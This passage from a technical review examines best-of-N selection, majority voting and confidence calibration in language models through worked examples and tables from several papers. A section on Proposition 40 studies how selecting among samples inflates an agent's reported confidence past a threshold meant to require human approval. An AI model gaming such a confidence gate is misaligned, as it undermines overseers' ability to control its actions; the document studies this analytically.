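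The same model also chose from the list of sampled answers while looking at the video again. It was right 58.95% of the time, against 58.90% for the vote. Another comparison in the paper implies 56.4%, which would make choosing slightly worse than voting. The model may have just picked the most common letter in the list, since it got only 27.7% of the questions right when answering directly without the list. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 62.0% when it chose among the same answers.

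### How much a score can gain

The gain from choosing the more confident of two samples can be calculated from p, the chance that a sample is right, and A, the chance that a right sample gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one. A is the type-2 AUROC within the question.

- Both samples are right with probability p², and either choice is then right.
- Exactly one is right with probability 2p(1 − p), and the rule picks it with probability A.
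- Both are wrong otherwise, and no choice helps.

Accuracy is therefore p² + 2p(1 − p)A. Subtracting p, the accuracy of a single sample, leaves

gain = p(1 − p)(2A − 1)

At p = 0.3 and A = 0.8, selection raises accuracy from 30% to 42.6%. At A = 0.5 it makes no difference to accuracy, and below 0.5 it lowers it, for example to 25.8% at A = 0.4.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model is right half the time and zero when it is always right or always wrong. The gain over a set of questions is the average of this expression. A model that always gets the same 30% of the questions right and always misses the rest gains nothing from best-of-2, however good its confidence score is.

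With more than two samples, A no longer determines the result. The table assumes that p is 0.3 and that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width.

| A | Accuracy, N = 2 | Accuracy, N = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.65 | 36% | 47% |
| 0.80 | 43% | 67% |
| 1.00 | 51% | 94% |

Under this assumption, even a mediocre score becomes useful as N grows. But real scores can have a few wrong answers at the very top. Suppose 90% of wrong answers score below every right answer and the other 10% score above every right answer. A is then 0.9, better than any imperfect score in the table. Accuracy is 47% with two samples and 53% with eight, but falls to 10% with 32, because 32 samples nearly always include a high-scoring wrong answer. The more samples the system draws, the more its choice depends on the extreme top of the score distribution, about which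 a pooled AUROC gives very little information.

### Self-certainty as a selector

Kang and colleagues saw signs of this when they compared several scores for selecting among Llama 3.1 8B's answers to recent mathematics problems. Accuracy kept improving as N rose to 32 and then 64 when they selected by self-certainty. It levelled off or fell after 16 samples when they used perplexity or the other measures, even though they had removed responses without a readable answer.

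Self-certainty still lost to majority voting on questions with a definite answer. Kang and colleagues therefore combined the two in a vote weighted by rank. The system sorts the N samples by self-certainty, and the sample ranked r casts

(N − r + 1)^k

votes for its answer. With k = 0 every sample has one vote, which is plain majority voting. As k grows, the top sample outweighs the others and the rule approaches best-of-N. Using ranks instead of the scores themselves limits the influence of a single sample with a freakishly high score.

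Suppose the top-ranked of six samples answers 12, the next two answer 15, and the last three answer 20. Best-of-N returns 12 and majority voting returns 20. With k = 1, the samples get 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes in rank order. The answer 15 then has 9 votes, while 12 and 20 have 6 each, so the weighted vote returns 15.

These are the accuracies on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, averaged over five repetitions:

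| Rule | N = 8 | N = 64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First readable answer | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| Highest self-certainty | 54.6% | 56.7% |
| Majority vote | 58.6% | 63.4% |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty | 59.1% | 63.5% |
| Vote weighted by rank, k = 1.2 | 58.9% | 64.1% |
| Highest average self-certainty per answer | 46.9% | 32.9% |

Choosing the answer with the highest self-certainty from 64 samples improves on a single sample by 7.6 points, so self-certainty helps distinguish better from worse answers to the same question. But voting, which doesn't use self-certainty, improves on a single sample by 14.3 points. Weighting the votes by self-certainty rank adds another 0.7 points.

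Even that lead depends on the choice of k. With k = 2, accuracy at N = 64 was 60.0%, well below plain voting. Kang and colleagues suggest k = 0.3 for up to 16 samples and k = 1.2 for 32 or more, but they chose these values partly from the MATH results, so the lead on new problems could be smaller. Across four sets of mathematics and code-reasoning questions, the best single value of k gave an average accuracy of 56.5%, against 56.2% for plain voting.

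In the last row of the table, choosing the answer with the highest average score gave accuracy well below that of a single sample. The average does not depend on how many samples gave the answer, so an answer that appears once with a high score beats one that appears 30 times with ordinary scores. With 64 samples, there is usually at least one such stray answer.

Best-of-N is more clearly useful where voting is impossible. When a model writes a program, nearly every sample is different, so there is no most common answer. Kang and colleagues tested two models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, on a set of programming problems. For both models, choosing the program with the highest self-certainty beat greedy decoding, in which the model always produces its most likely next token, and the results improved as N rose.

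### Weighting a vote by confidence

Other weighted votes, including Taubenfeld and colleagues', use the scores directly. DeepConf, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2025, computes confidence from token probabilities and can also discard the least confident samples before the vote.

Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two uses of DeepConf's confidence score in *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation*: weighting votes and selecting a single answer. For each problem from the AIME mathematics competition, they drew 128 samples from a pool of 256, and repeated the draw 64 times. For the weighted vote, they averaged the confidence over the last 2,048 tokens of each sample and dropped the half of the samples with the lowest averages.

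| Model and year of AIME | One sample | Highest score | Plain vote | Weighted vote | pass@128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B, 2024 | 60.3% | 65.0% | 75.4% | 77.8% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, 2025 | 46.7% | 43.1% | 66.5% | 66.8% | 83.1% |
| DAPO-Qwen 32B, 2024 | 51.8% | 53.9% | 66.7% | 66.8% | 83.8% |
| DAPO-Qwen 32B, 2025 | 36.4% | 38.9% | 41.8% | 44.8% | 68.8% |

Choosing the most confident of 128 samples was on average only 1.4 points better than taking one sample, and in one case it was worse. Weighting votes by the same confidence scores improved on plain voting by 1.4 points. These gains are small, and each test had 30 problems. Repeated draws from the same pool show that the gains don't depend on which samples came up, but they don't show whether the gains would recur on other problems.

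Weighting votes by a version of P(True) gave similar results. It raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy on the 2024 problems by 3.7 points over plain voting and made no difference for DAPO-Qwen 32B.

A vote makes better use of a weak score than best-of-N does because it adds up many scores, so their errors partly cancel, while best-of-N depends only on the highest score. The vote also uses agreement among the samples, which is evidence about correctness that a score computed for each sample separately doesn't contain.

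A better score narrows this gap but doesn't close it. Zhuang and colleagues trained a small add-on to the model to estimate correctness from its internal states. Weighting votes by this score beat plain voting by 2 to 8 points. Choosing the single answer with the highest score did worse than the weighted vote in all four cases, by an average of 8.9 points, compared with 13.8 points when using DeepConf's score. Zhuang and colleagues report in the paper's text that choosing the top-scored answer loses more than 10 points on average.

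Best-of-N may take less compute than voting, because it can drop samples before they are complete, whereas a vote needs finished answers. Zhuang and colleagues tested a rule that removes the lower-scoring half of the samples after every 300 tokens until one remains. They estimate that such pruning saves nearly 90% of the generated tokens when answers are about 6,000 tokens long. But with DeepConf's score, the surviving sample was right 48.3% of the time on average, no better than the 48.8% for a single sample drawn at random. With the trained score, it was right 54.5% of the time. Pruning early is worthwhile only if the score can already separate good reasoning from bad in unfinished samples.

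Olvera, Stamatiadis and Richard (2026) found the same ordering for audio in *Confidence-Aware Aggregation for Multimodal Audio Reasoning*. They had four models answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions about audio recordings and used the average log-probability of the whole output as the confidence score. The table shows the average rise in accuracy when the number of samples increased from 3 to 16.

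| Rule | Gain in accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Random sample | 1.3 points |
| Highest score | 1.1 points |
| Majority vote | 2.8 points |
| Vote weighted by rank | 3.5 points |

A randomly picked sample should not become more accurate when more samples are drawn. Its accuracy rose here because each run used a new set of temperatures, spread between 0.1 and 1. The extra samples therefore improved best-of-N no more than the change in temperatures improved a random pick. The temperatures may also have distorted the choice, because samples at low temperature consist mostly of likely tokens and so tend to have high scores whether or not their answers are right.

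Weighting helped most when the samples disagreed. When no answer had half of the samples, weighted voting beat plain voting by 2 to 3 points. When at least three-quarters of the samples agreed, it made almost no difference, because weights can rarely overturn a large majority. Olvera and colleagues searched for the best settings of the weighted rules but don't report testing them on separate questions, so these gains are probably somewhat too high.

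### Probe, vote and ceiling

A probe of the model's hidden states might select answers better than token probabilities do, since it is often better calibrated and better at ranking answers to different questions. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* tested this by sampling 32 answers per question from two reasoning models and returning the answer with the highest probe score.

| Model | Questions | Highest probe score | Majority vote | pass@32 |
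| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 14B | TriviaQA | 77.8% | 77.1% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | EntityQuestions | 31.5% | 30.6% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | NQ-open | 45.8% | 49.2% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | SimpleQA | 7.4% | 7.7% | 24.6% |
| Ministral 8B | TriviaQA | 71.7% | 72.8% | 84.4% |
| Ministral 8B | EntityQuestions | 23.1% | 23.7% | 36.3% |
| Ministral 8B | NQ-open | 40.6% | 40.5% | 63.1% |
| Ministral 8B | SimpleQA | 7.2% | 7.8% | 26.2% |

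The probe beat the vote in three of the eight cases, each time by less than a percentage point. On TriviaQA, where Qwen's average sample was right about 73% of the time, the probe closed about a third of the gap between that average and the pass@32 ceiling. Going from 16 to 32 samples raised the ceiling from 86.0% to 87.9%, but the accuracy of the probe's choices stayed at 77.8%.

The same probe had an AUROC of 0.948 on pooled answers to the TriviaQA questions. When it had to separate right from wrong answers to the same question, its AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral, no better than ranking the answers by how often each appeared. The probe mostly detects whether the model knows the subject of the question. That is useful for abstention, but it doesn't help choose among the 32 answers to a question because it is the same for all of them.

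Selection accuracy on TriviaQA ranged only from 74.8% to 77.8% across all 40 layers of Qwen3 14B, so using a different layer would not have recovered the missing ten points. A different kind of probe might do better. This one learned from answers pooled across many questions, and a probe can do well on such data by recognising easy questions, without learning to compare answers to the same question.

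Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, measured selection more directly by leaving out every question on which the samples were all right or all wrong. Pass@N is 100% on the remaining questions, so accuracy equals the selection rate. The model was the very small Qwen3 0.6B, after reinforcement learning on each of two tasks, Countdown (combining four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Each rule chose among 32 samples.

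| Rule | Countdown | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 56.1% | 63.8% |
| Log-probability of the sample | 75.7% | 63.1% |
| Majority vote | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| Shortest reasoning | 86.9% | 69.9% |
| Trained inverse model | 96.9% | 76.5% |

Choosing by the model's own confidence matched the vote on Countdown, but on GSM8K it was no better than a random choice and scored 12 points below the vote. Countdown favours confidence because each answer is a whole arithmetic expression and several expressions can reach the target, so correct answers may split the vote. Correct answers to a GSM8K problem all give the same number, so their votes count together.

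Choosing the sample with the shortest reasoning beat choosing by log-probability on both tasks, because in long attempts the model was often still searching for a solution. A selector based on confidence should at least beat this rule, which needs only the text of the samples.

The inverse model in the last row is a copy of the original model that Korman trained on right and wrong samples. It scores how likely the reasoning would be if the proposed answer were correct. On the 141 GSM8K questions where most samples were wrong, it picked a right answer 38.3% of the time, compared with 19.3% for voting. Where most samples were right, it picked a right answer 92.7% of the time, compared with 99.7% for voting. The samples therefore contained evidence of correctness that neither voting nor the original model's own probabilities captured, but extracting that evidence required training on marked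 answers.

### When a vote makes matters worse

Majority voting is the rule that most confidence scores fail to beat, but it can also lower accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A single sample is right 40% of the time. A vote among three returns the right answer only if at least two samples give it:

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 35%

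With five samples, accuracy is 32%, and it approaches zero as N grows. If the 60% were instead spread evenly over six wrong answers, the right answer would be the most common one and accuracy would approach 100%. As the number of votes grows, accuracy on each question approaches either 0% or 100%, depending only on whether the model's most common answer is right.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how often voting does harm. Two small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, each answered all 198 GPQA Diamond questions 64 times at a temperature of 0.7. Bahuguna counts a question as harmed if a vote among 64 samples is less likely to be right than a single sample.

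| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions harmed | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| 95% interval | 49.5% to 63.6% | 59.1% to 71.7% |
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote among 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised the average, because the losses are mostly small and the gains can be large. Suppose a model answers ten questions. On six of them it is right 15% of the time and gives a particular wrong answer more often. On the other four it is right 60% of the time. Its average accuracy is 33%. A vote over very many samples gets the six wrong and the four right, so accuracy falls on most questions but the average rises to 40%.

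An operator who cares about the average and can't tell the two kinds of question apart should therefore still vote. The share of questions harmed is a poor guide to that decision, because it counts a fall from 2% to zero the same as a fall from 47% to zero. But voting can harm many questions while raising the average, and a user who asks one of them gets a worse answer for 64 times the computation.

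Qwen's gain in average accuracy is also less reliable than it looks, because all of it came from the 47 easier questions that Bahuguna used to form the hypotheses. On the 151 questions reserved for testing them, voting left Qwen's average accuracy unchanged at 31.8%, and the rate of harm was 60.3%, far above the 33% threshold Bahuguna had set in advance. Llama gained five points on the reserved questions, but its accuracy on the full set was 27.3%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so its result is weaker evidence about what voting does to a competent model.

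A system that knew the best number of samples for each question, from 1 to 64, could reach 48.6% accuracy with Qwen and 44.0% with Llama. These ceilings are 14 and 17 points above the accuracy of a single sample, but Bahuguna chose each question's number and measured its accuracy on the same samples. Checks with held-out samples suggest that gains of 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama are more realistic.

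### Two gates that failed

To recover some of this, Bahuguna tried two gates, rules that use a few samples to decide whether to take a full vote. The agreement gate draws eight samples. If at least 75% give the same answer, it returns that answer, and otherwise it votes among 64. It reached 36.8% with Qwen and 31.2% with Llama, within about 0.1 points of always voting among 64, and no other setting did meaningfully better. But it used fewer samples, about 40 per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama.

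Bahuguna calls this failure unexplained, but the gate's design accounts for much of it. When six of eight samples agree, a vote among 64 will usually return the same answer. In every other case, the gate uses the 64-sample vote. To avoid the harm, the gate would have to fall back on a single sample when the model's most common answer is wrong, and neither branch does this. The result shows that this gate can't protect against a misleading majority, but not how well a different gate could use agreement.

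The published intervals are also very wide. Bahuguna predicted that the agreement gate would capture at most 10% of the improvement available from choosing perfectly between one sample and 64. The estimate for Qwen was 0.8%, with an interval from −89% to 68%, and Llama's was similar. The prediction counted as correct because it concerned only the estimate, but the intervals don't rule out a much larger effect.

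The entropy gate draws four samples and returns their most common answer if the model's average uncertainty per token is low enough. It also made almost no difference compared with a full vote, even though Bahuguna chose its threshold on the questions used to test it. This is because the answer had almost no influence on the average, which instead measured how predictable the prose was. A response averaged 602 tokens, of which one was the answer. In a sample of responses, average entropy was 0.2232 over the whole text, 0.2237 without the answer token, and 0.0536 at the answer token.

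### Confidence at the answer token

The natural correction is to measure confidence only where the model states its answer. Bahuguna drew another 64 samples per question from Qwen2.5 7B and recorded the margin at the option letter. A margin of 10 corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1.

The margins were large even for samples that disagreed with the most common answer. On 69 questions reserved for this test, these samples had a median margin of at least 20.4, or odds of hundreds of millions to one, and at least 75.5% of them had margins above 10. One would expect this if the answer letter mostly repeats the conclusion of the reasoning before it.

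The model's confidence still carries some information, but it is the kind that helps a model decide when to abstain. The table shows how much more often right samples had a margin above 10 than wrong ones did.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All samples pooled across questions | +5.9 points | +1.6 to +9.9 |
| Right and wrong samples on the same question | −1.4 points | −5.0 to +2.2 |

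Across all questions, 82.0% of right samples and 76.2% of wrong ones had a margin above 10. The difference disappeared within the 186 questions that had both right and wrong samples. A high margin is therefore weak evidence that the model can answer the question, and this test found no evidence that it shows which of several conflicting answers to trust.

The two intervals overlap slightly, so there could still be a small within-question signal, as large as the weaker pooled estimates. The test also used a single cut-off at 10, so it could have missed a difference elsewhere in the distribution. Bahuguna did not build a selector from the margin, and says a rule combining the margin with length or agreement might still work.

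These figures come from the third version of the paper, which lists many corrections that affect how much weight each claim can bear. In the first version, the only one reviewers saw, Bahuguna attributed both gates' failures to confidence that "does not track correctness", but withdrew that explanation after finding the fault in the entropy measure and the positive pooled result for the margin. The second version included samples whose margins the software could only bound from below, although the text described only measured margins. Removing them changed the pooled difference from 6.0 to 5.9 points and the within-question difference from −1.7 to −1.4, without altering either conclusion.

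The second version also reported that a method for estimating the best number of samples per question beat a simple baseline when it used four or eight samples. Bahuguna reran the comparison with 20 different random draws, and the method beat the baseline in only 8 of them with four samples and 14 with eight. The current version marks both results as unsupported.

The margin result also comes from only one model. Bahuguna registered a replication on a second model and collected some of the samples, but 29% of the responses hit the token limit before finishing. Scoring only the finished responses would have biased the results toward questions with short solutions, so Bahuguna did not evaluate the replication. Three reasoning models were either unavailable through commercial interfaces or too expensive to test that way.

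An experiment by Iwase and colleagues (2026), cited by Bahuguna, provides evidence that the reasoning itself helps distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. They cut off a model's reasoning partway, let the model finish it again, and checked whether it reached the same answer. In all 20 combinations of reasoning model and question set, the model did so more often when its original answer was right, with within-question AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.80. In the earlier example, with p = 0.3, those values would raise the accuracy of best-of-2 from 30% to between 32% and 43%, but regenerating the reasoning would take extra compute.

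## Whether best-of-N makes the confidence itself more accurate

Best-of-N selection can return a better answer than a single sample would. An operator may also want to show the returned answer's score to the user or use it to decide whether to abstain. An invented example shows how this score can be less trustworthy than a single sample's, even though the model has done N times as much work.

Half of the questions are easy, and the model gets them right 90% of the time. The other half are hard, and it gets them right 30% of the time. Its confidence score for each sample is either "sure" or "unsure". The score is "sure" for 80% of samples on easy questions and 20% on hard ones, but on any given question, "sure" samples are no more likely to be right than "unsure" ones.

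With one sample per question, four in five "sure" answers come from easy questions, so "sure" answers are right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time. If the system instead draws four samples and returns a "sure" one when there is one, a much larger share of its "sure" answers come from hard questions. This is because the chance of getting at least one "sure" sample is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, on a hard question, while an easy question almost always produces one.

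| Samples | Returned answers that are "sure" | Accuracy of "sure" answers | Type-2 AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 78% | 0.69 |
| 4 | 79% | 68% | 0.63 |
| 16 | 99% | 60% | 0.51 |

Overall accuracy is 60% in every row because the score is unrelated to correctness among answers to the same question. With one sample, an operator could cut the error rate from 40% to 22% by releasing only the "sure" answers. With 16 samples, nearly every question has a "sure" answer, so abstaining on the rest barely lowers the error rate.

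### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, analysed a general form of this problem in business decisions. An analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest is likely to be too high, so the chosen option tends to be worth less than estimated. In their simplest example, which the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth zero and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 too high.

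The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in actual quality, because the option chosen is then usually the best one. Smith and Winkler corrected some of their numbers for this case in 2007, but the pattern remained.

In best-of-N, the samples are the options and the confidence scores are the estimates. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for a similar problem, in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps the version that does best on a small test. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the winner's score is too high by an average of

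(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the average maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. If half the variance is real, half of the winner's lead over the average candidate is noise. In Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 test questions, the winner's real lead was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead.

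### Why calibrating single answers is not enough

An engineer could grade some single answers and replace "sure" with 78% and "unsure" with 42%, which would be perfectly calibrated for single answers. But the answers that best-of-4 returns would average 71% confidence and still be only 60% accurate. With 16 samples, confidence would average 77%.

Calibration describes an answer drawn at random, but best-of-N picks the answer with the highest score. If the winner scores 0.85, all the other samples scored lower. That would be unusual on an easy question, where many samples score above 0.85, so a winning score of 0.85 suggests that the question is hard in a way that the same score on a lone sample does not.

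Zhuang, Su and colleagues (*StartLux-Decision*, 2026) prove a general version of this. They assume that samples are independent once the question is fixed, that easier questions tend to get higher scores, and that among answers with the same score, those to easier questions are at least as likely to be right. Under these assumptions, the accuracy of selected answers with a given score cannot rise as N grows. If the score was calibrated for single answers, it is either still calibrated for the selected ones or too high.

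The winning answers stay calibrated if knowing the question's difficulty would add nothing to what the score already indicates about whether an answer is correct. This is true in Taubenfeld and colleagues' thought experiment, where all the samples for a question have the same score, so picking the highest score can't favor overestimates.

When scores are noisier, the remedy is to use all the candidates' scores to estimate the chance that the winner is right. In the example, this means counting the "sure" samples. If k of four are "sure", the odds that the question is easy are 4^(2k − 4) to 1.

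| "Sure" samples out of 4 | Share of questions | Chance that the question is easy | Chance that the returned answer is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 21% | 99.6% | 90% |
| 3 | 22% | 94% | 86% |
| 2 | 15% | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 22% | 6% | 34% |
| 0 | 21% | 0.4% | 30% |

An operator who releases an answer only when at least three of the four samples are "sure" gets 88% accuracy at 42% coverage. The number of "sure" samples has a type-2 AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.63 for the winner's own score and 0.69 for a single sample. Taking the highest score therefore discarded information in the four samples about when to abstain.

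The probabilities in the last column are right whichever sample the system returns, because once all four scores are known, knowing which sample was selected adds no information. Zhuang, Su and colleagues prove that, in general, selection cannot harm a probability's calibration if the probability is accurate given everything the selection rule uses.

Smith and Winkler also recommended a Bayesian correction, which adjusts each estimate using what the analyst knew beforehand. Hu and Tang's version moves the winner's score towards the candidates' average score, and moves it further when more of the variance is noise. With 16 test questions, it reduced the average error in the winners' estimated lead from 5.0 percentage points to 0.6.

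### How large the effect is in practice

*StartLux-Decision* presents a family of models that choose among listed options and give each a probability. It also contains the most extensive measurements of how selection affects calibration. Nine models served as verifiers, which read a question and a proposed answer and estimate the probability that the answer is right. Three were the paper's own models, two were similar models from other developers, and four were general chat models. The questions covered arithmetic and reasoning.

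The paper's 9-billion-parameter verifier was slightly underconfident about single answers. Of those it scored between 80% and 90%, 92% were right. When it picked the best of 32 answers, only 78% of the winners with scores in that range were right.

The researchers then calibrated the verifiers on single answers and tested 113 pairs, each made up of a model that writes answers and a verifier that scores them. With 16 samples, the verifier's confidence in the selected answers was too high in 111 of the 113 pairs. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew with N in all 126 runs that varied N. On datasets new to the models, confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.8 to 14.6 percentage points.

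Zhuang, Su and colleagues also checked whether the scores of the other samples help predict if the winning answer is right, beyond what its own score shows. They took answers that the 9-billion-parameter verifier had scored between 0.8 and 0.9, and grouped them by the average score of the other samples for the same question. The answers were right 75.6% of the time when the other samples scored low, 93.4% when they scored in the middle and 98.3% when they scored high.

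Their correction, policy-aware calibration, uses this information without changing the underlying models. An engineer runs the selection procedure on questions with known answers and marks each returned answer right or wrong. A logistic regression then predicts whether an answer is right from its score, the average score of the candidates, N and the logarithm of N. Finally, a non-decreasing step function adjusts the predictions.

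The paper applied the same idea to systems that use confidence to decide which questions get more computation. These systems also distort calibration, because the questions they select are not a random sample. The table shows confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

| System | Calibrated on single answers | Policy-aware calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-N | +0.8 to +14.6 | −1.2 to +0.3 |
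| Reason at length only when unsure | up to +16 | −1.5 to +2.1 |
| Pass doubtful questions to a larger model | +2.3 to +8.4 | −0.6 to +0.5 |
| Select an answer, then reason at length | +2.1 to +7.3 | −1.4 to +0.7 |

The best-of-N correction worked for N from 2 to 32, although the researchers had fitted it only at 1, 4 and 16. It was less reliable when fitted on one source of questions and applied to others, leaving up to 6.1 points of overconfidence.

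Abstention thresholds failed in the same way. The researchers set thresholds on single answers to keep the error rate to at most 5%, then applied them to the winners of best-of-16. The error rate exceeded 5% in 44 of 67 pairs, but in none when the thresholds were set on winners. For best-of-32 on new datasets, the paper's own verifiers had error rates of 7.6% to 10.1% with thresholds set on single answers and 3.5% to 4.3% with thresholds set on winners.

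The published totals combine pairs in which a model judged its own answers with pairs in which it judged another model's. Five of the nine verifiers were specialised decision models, so much of the evidence probably concerns one model judging another. The mechanism does not depend on which model assigns the score, but the size of the effect might. A model tends to rate its own answers as plausible, so its scores could be noisier measures of correctness, which would allow more upward errors.

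An earlier sign of the problem comes from prompting methods that use the same model that wrote the answers. *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (2024) found that prompts which break a problem into steps improved calibration overall, while methods that choose among several candidates may have harmed it. The paper suggests that these selection methods need their own way of extracting confidence, so part of the harm may come from how the researchers extracted the scores.

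### What Proposition 40 proves

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study an AI agent that may act without human approval only if it reports a confidence of at least r_min. Their Proposition 40 concerns a task on which the agent's true chance of success, p*, is below r_min, so an accurate report would not be high enough. The agent draws N independent responses, each with its own reported confidence r, and a separate scorer picks the response it rates highest. The proposition assumes that

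- two responses never get exactly the same rating from the scorer
- there is some chance that a response reports at least r_min
- among responses that report at least r_min, one with a higher report never gets a lower rating

The error of a report r is (r − p*)². According to the proposition, among responses with reports of at least r_min, the average error is at least as large for selected responses as for single ones, and strictly larger if N is at least two and the reports vary. If the rating always rises with the report, as it does when the system selects by confidence itself, the average error never shrinks as N grows, and it approaches the error of the highest report the model ever gives.

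Suppose p* is 0.5, r_min is 0.7 and the reports are spread evenly between 0.4 and 1. Single responses that pass have an average report of 0.85 and an average squared error of 0.13. As the number of samples grows, the selected report approaches 1 and its squared error approaches 0.25.

The proposition compares every report with the same p*, even though some responses to the task are right and others wrong. Suppose a model is right half the time and reports 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one. Selecting the highest report would almost always return a right answer with a confidence of 1, so the confidence would be perfectly calibrated. Under the proposition, its error would still be 0.25. The proposition therefore does not show that selection must harm calibration when the score carries information about individual answers.

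The result also covers only reports that were too high to begin with, since any report of at least r_min exceeds p* on these tasks. It doesn't apply to tasks that the agent can do reliably, or show whether confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Lovén and colleagues also note that without the third assumption, the error can fall as N grows.

The experiment tested Qwen2.5 7B on 100 tasks in arithmetic, factual knowledge and programming. The reported confidence was the geometric mean of the token probabilities. In the main runs, the selector had access to the correctness of each response. Selecting the response with the best Brier score out of 32 halved the average Brier score. Adding a large reward for passing the confidence threshold made the average score 41% worse than without that reward. Two other models of about 9 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

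Lovén and colleagues conclude that selection alone does not cause miscalibration. But their selector had access to the correct answers, so it could return a confident right answer, or an unconfident wrong one if no sample was right. No deployed system can do this. A control run that selected only on the model's own confidence is closer to real use. It favoured the most extreme reports, which in practice were high ones, averaging 0.96. The returned scores were less accurate than those from a single sample, with a Brier score of 0.60 compared with about 0.55 (calculated from the published change). The difference is small, and the test covers only one small model.

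### Thinking longer about one answer

A model can also use extra computation for a longer chain of reasoning instead of more samples. In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) examined whether this helps with abstention. They tested two open 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1, on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, with reasoning budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens. If a model was about to stop early, the software added the word "Wait" to keep it going. When the model reached its token limit, the software forced an answer. The confidence score was the summed log-probability of the answer's tokens.

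As the budget grew, DeepSeek-R1-32B became more confident in its right answers on average, even though it was solving more problems. It also answered more questions at a high confidence threshold. Accuracy among the answered questions sometimes fell, but the total score can still rise when this happens. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, answering five questions correctly earns 5 points, while answering 20 with 16 right earns 12.

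Under that scoring rule, both models did much better with a threshold of 0.95 than when they answered everything. DeepSeek-R1-32B also scored well above s1 at large budgets, although the two were similar without abstention. Jurayj and colleagues take the results as evidence that longer reasoning helps models separate their right answers from their wrong ones. Rising confidence in right answers supports this only if confidence in wrong answers rises less, and they don't report AUROC, which would settle the question. The results also come from only thirty problems.

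Confidence in wrong answers can rise. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that calibration error increased with more reasoning on questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning. All of these answers are wrong, so the error equals the model's average confidence in them. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, the error rose by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

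Longer reasoning can therefore worsen calibration and still help with abstention. In *StartLux-Decision*, the 4-billion-parameter model normally answers at once when confident and otherwise blends the probabilities from before and after reasoning. This normal output had a calibration error of 3.7 points, compared with 8.1 points for its answers after reasoning. Yet with an error target of 5%, an operator could release only 2% of the normal output, because some of the immediate answers with very high confidence were wrong. Accepting only answers that followed reasoning raised coverage to 23%.

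*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident with larger reasoning budgets. This is weaker evidence because the model's task was to guess how much confidence climate and health experts had assigned to a statement, not to judge its own answers.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, gave 47 trick questions to Llama 3.1 8B. Its expected calibration error fell from 0.104 with a small reasoning budget to 0.015 with the largest, the opposite of what the title suggests. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget. These results cannot both be true of the same answers, because expected calibration error is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

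### Reasoning, averaging and taking the maximum

Longer reasoning can add evidence about an answer, such as a check that exposes a mistake. It ends with one answer and one score, so the optimizer's curse, which comes from selecting among scores, does not arise. But a long argument for a wrong answer can also make the model more confident in that answer.

A model's confidence before reasoning also measures something different from its confidence afterwards. *CALIBER* (2026) treats confidence before reasoning as an estimate of whether the model can solve the question, and confidence afterwards as an estimate of whether a particular answer is right. It trains each against its own target. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) uses confidence before reasoning to decide how much computation to give a question, and confidence afterwards to weight answers when combining them.

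Averaging the scores of several samples cancels some of the noise, though it adds no new line of argument. Taking the maximum reduces the noise less and adds a bias. The table assumes that each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.

| Score used for the question | Average error | Standard deviation of the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sample | 0 | 1.00 |
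| Average of four | 0 | 0.50 |
| Highest of four | +1.03 | 0.70 |

The highest of four scores is too high on average, but it varies less than a single score. If the errors have the same spread on every question, taking the maximum raises all the scores by about the same amount. Calibration then gets worse, but the ranking of easy questions above hard ones may improve. Averaging the four scores would improve the ranking more. Neither method corrects an error that all the samples share.

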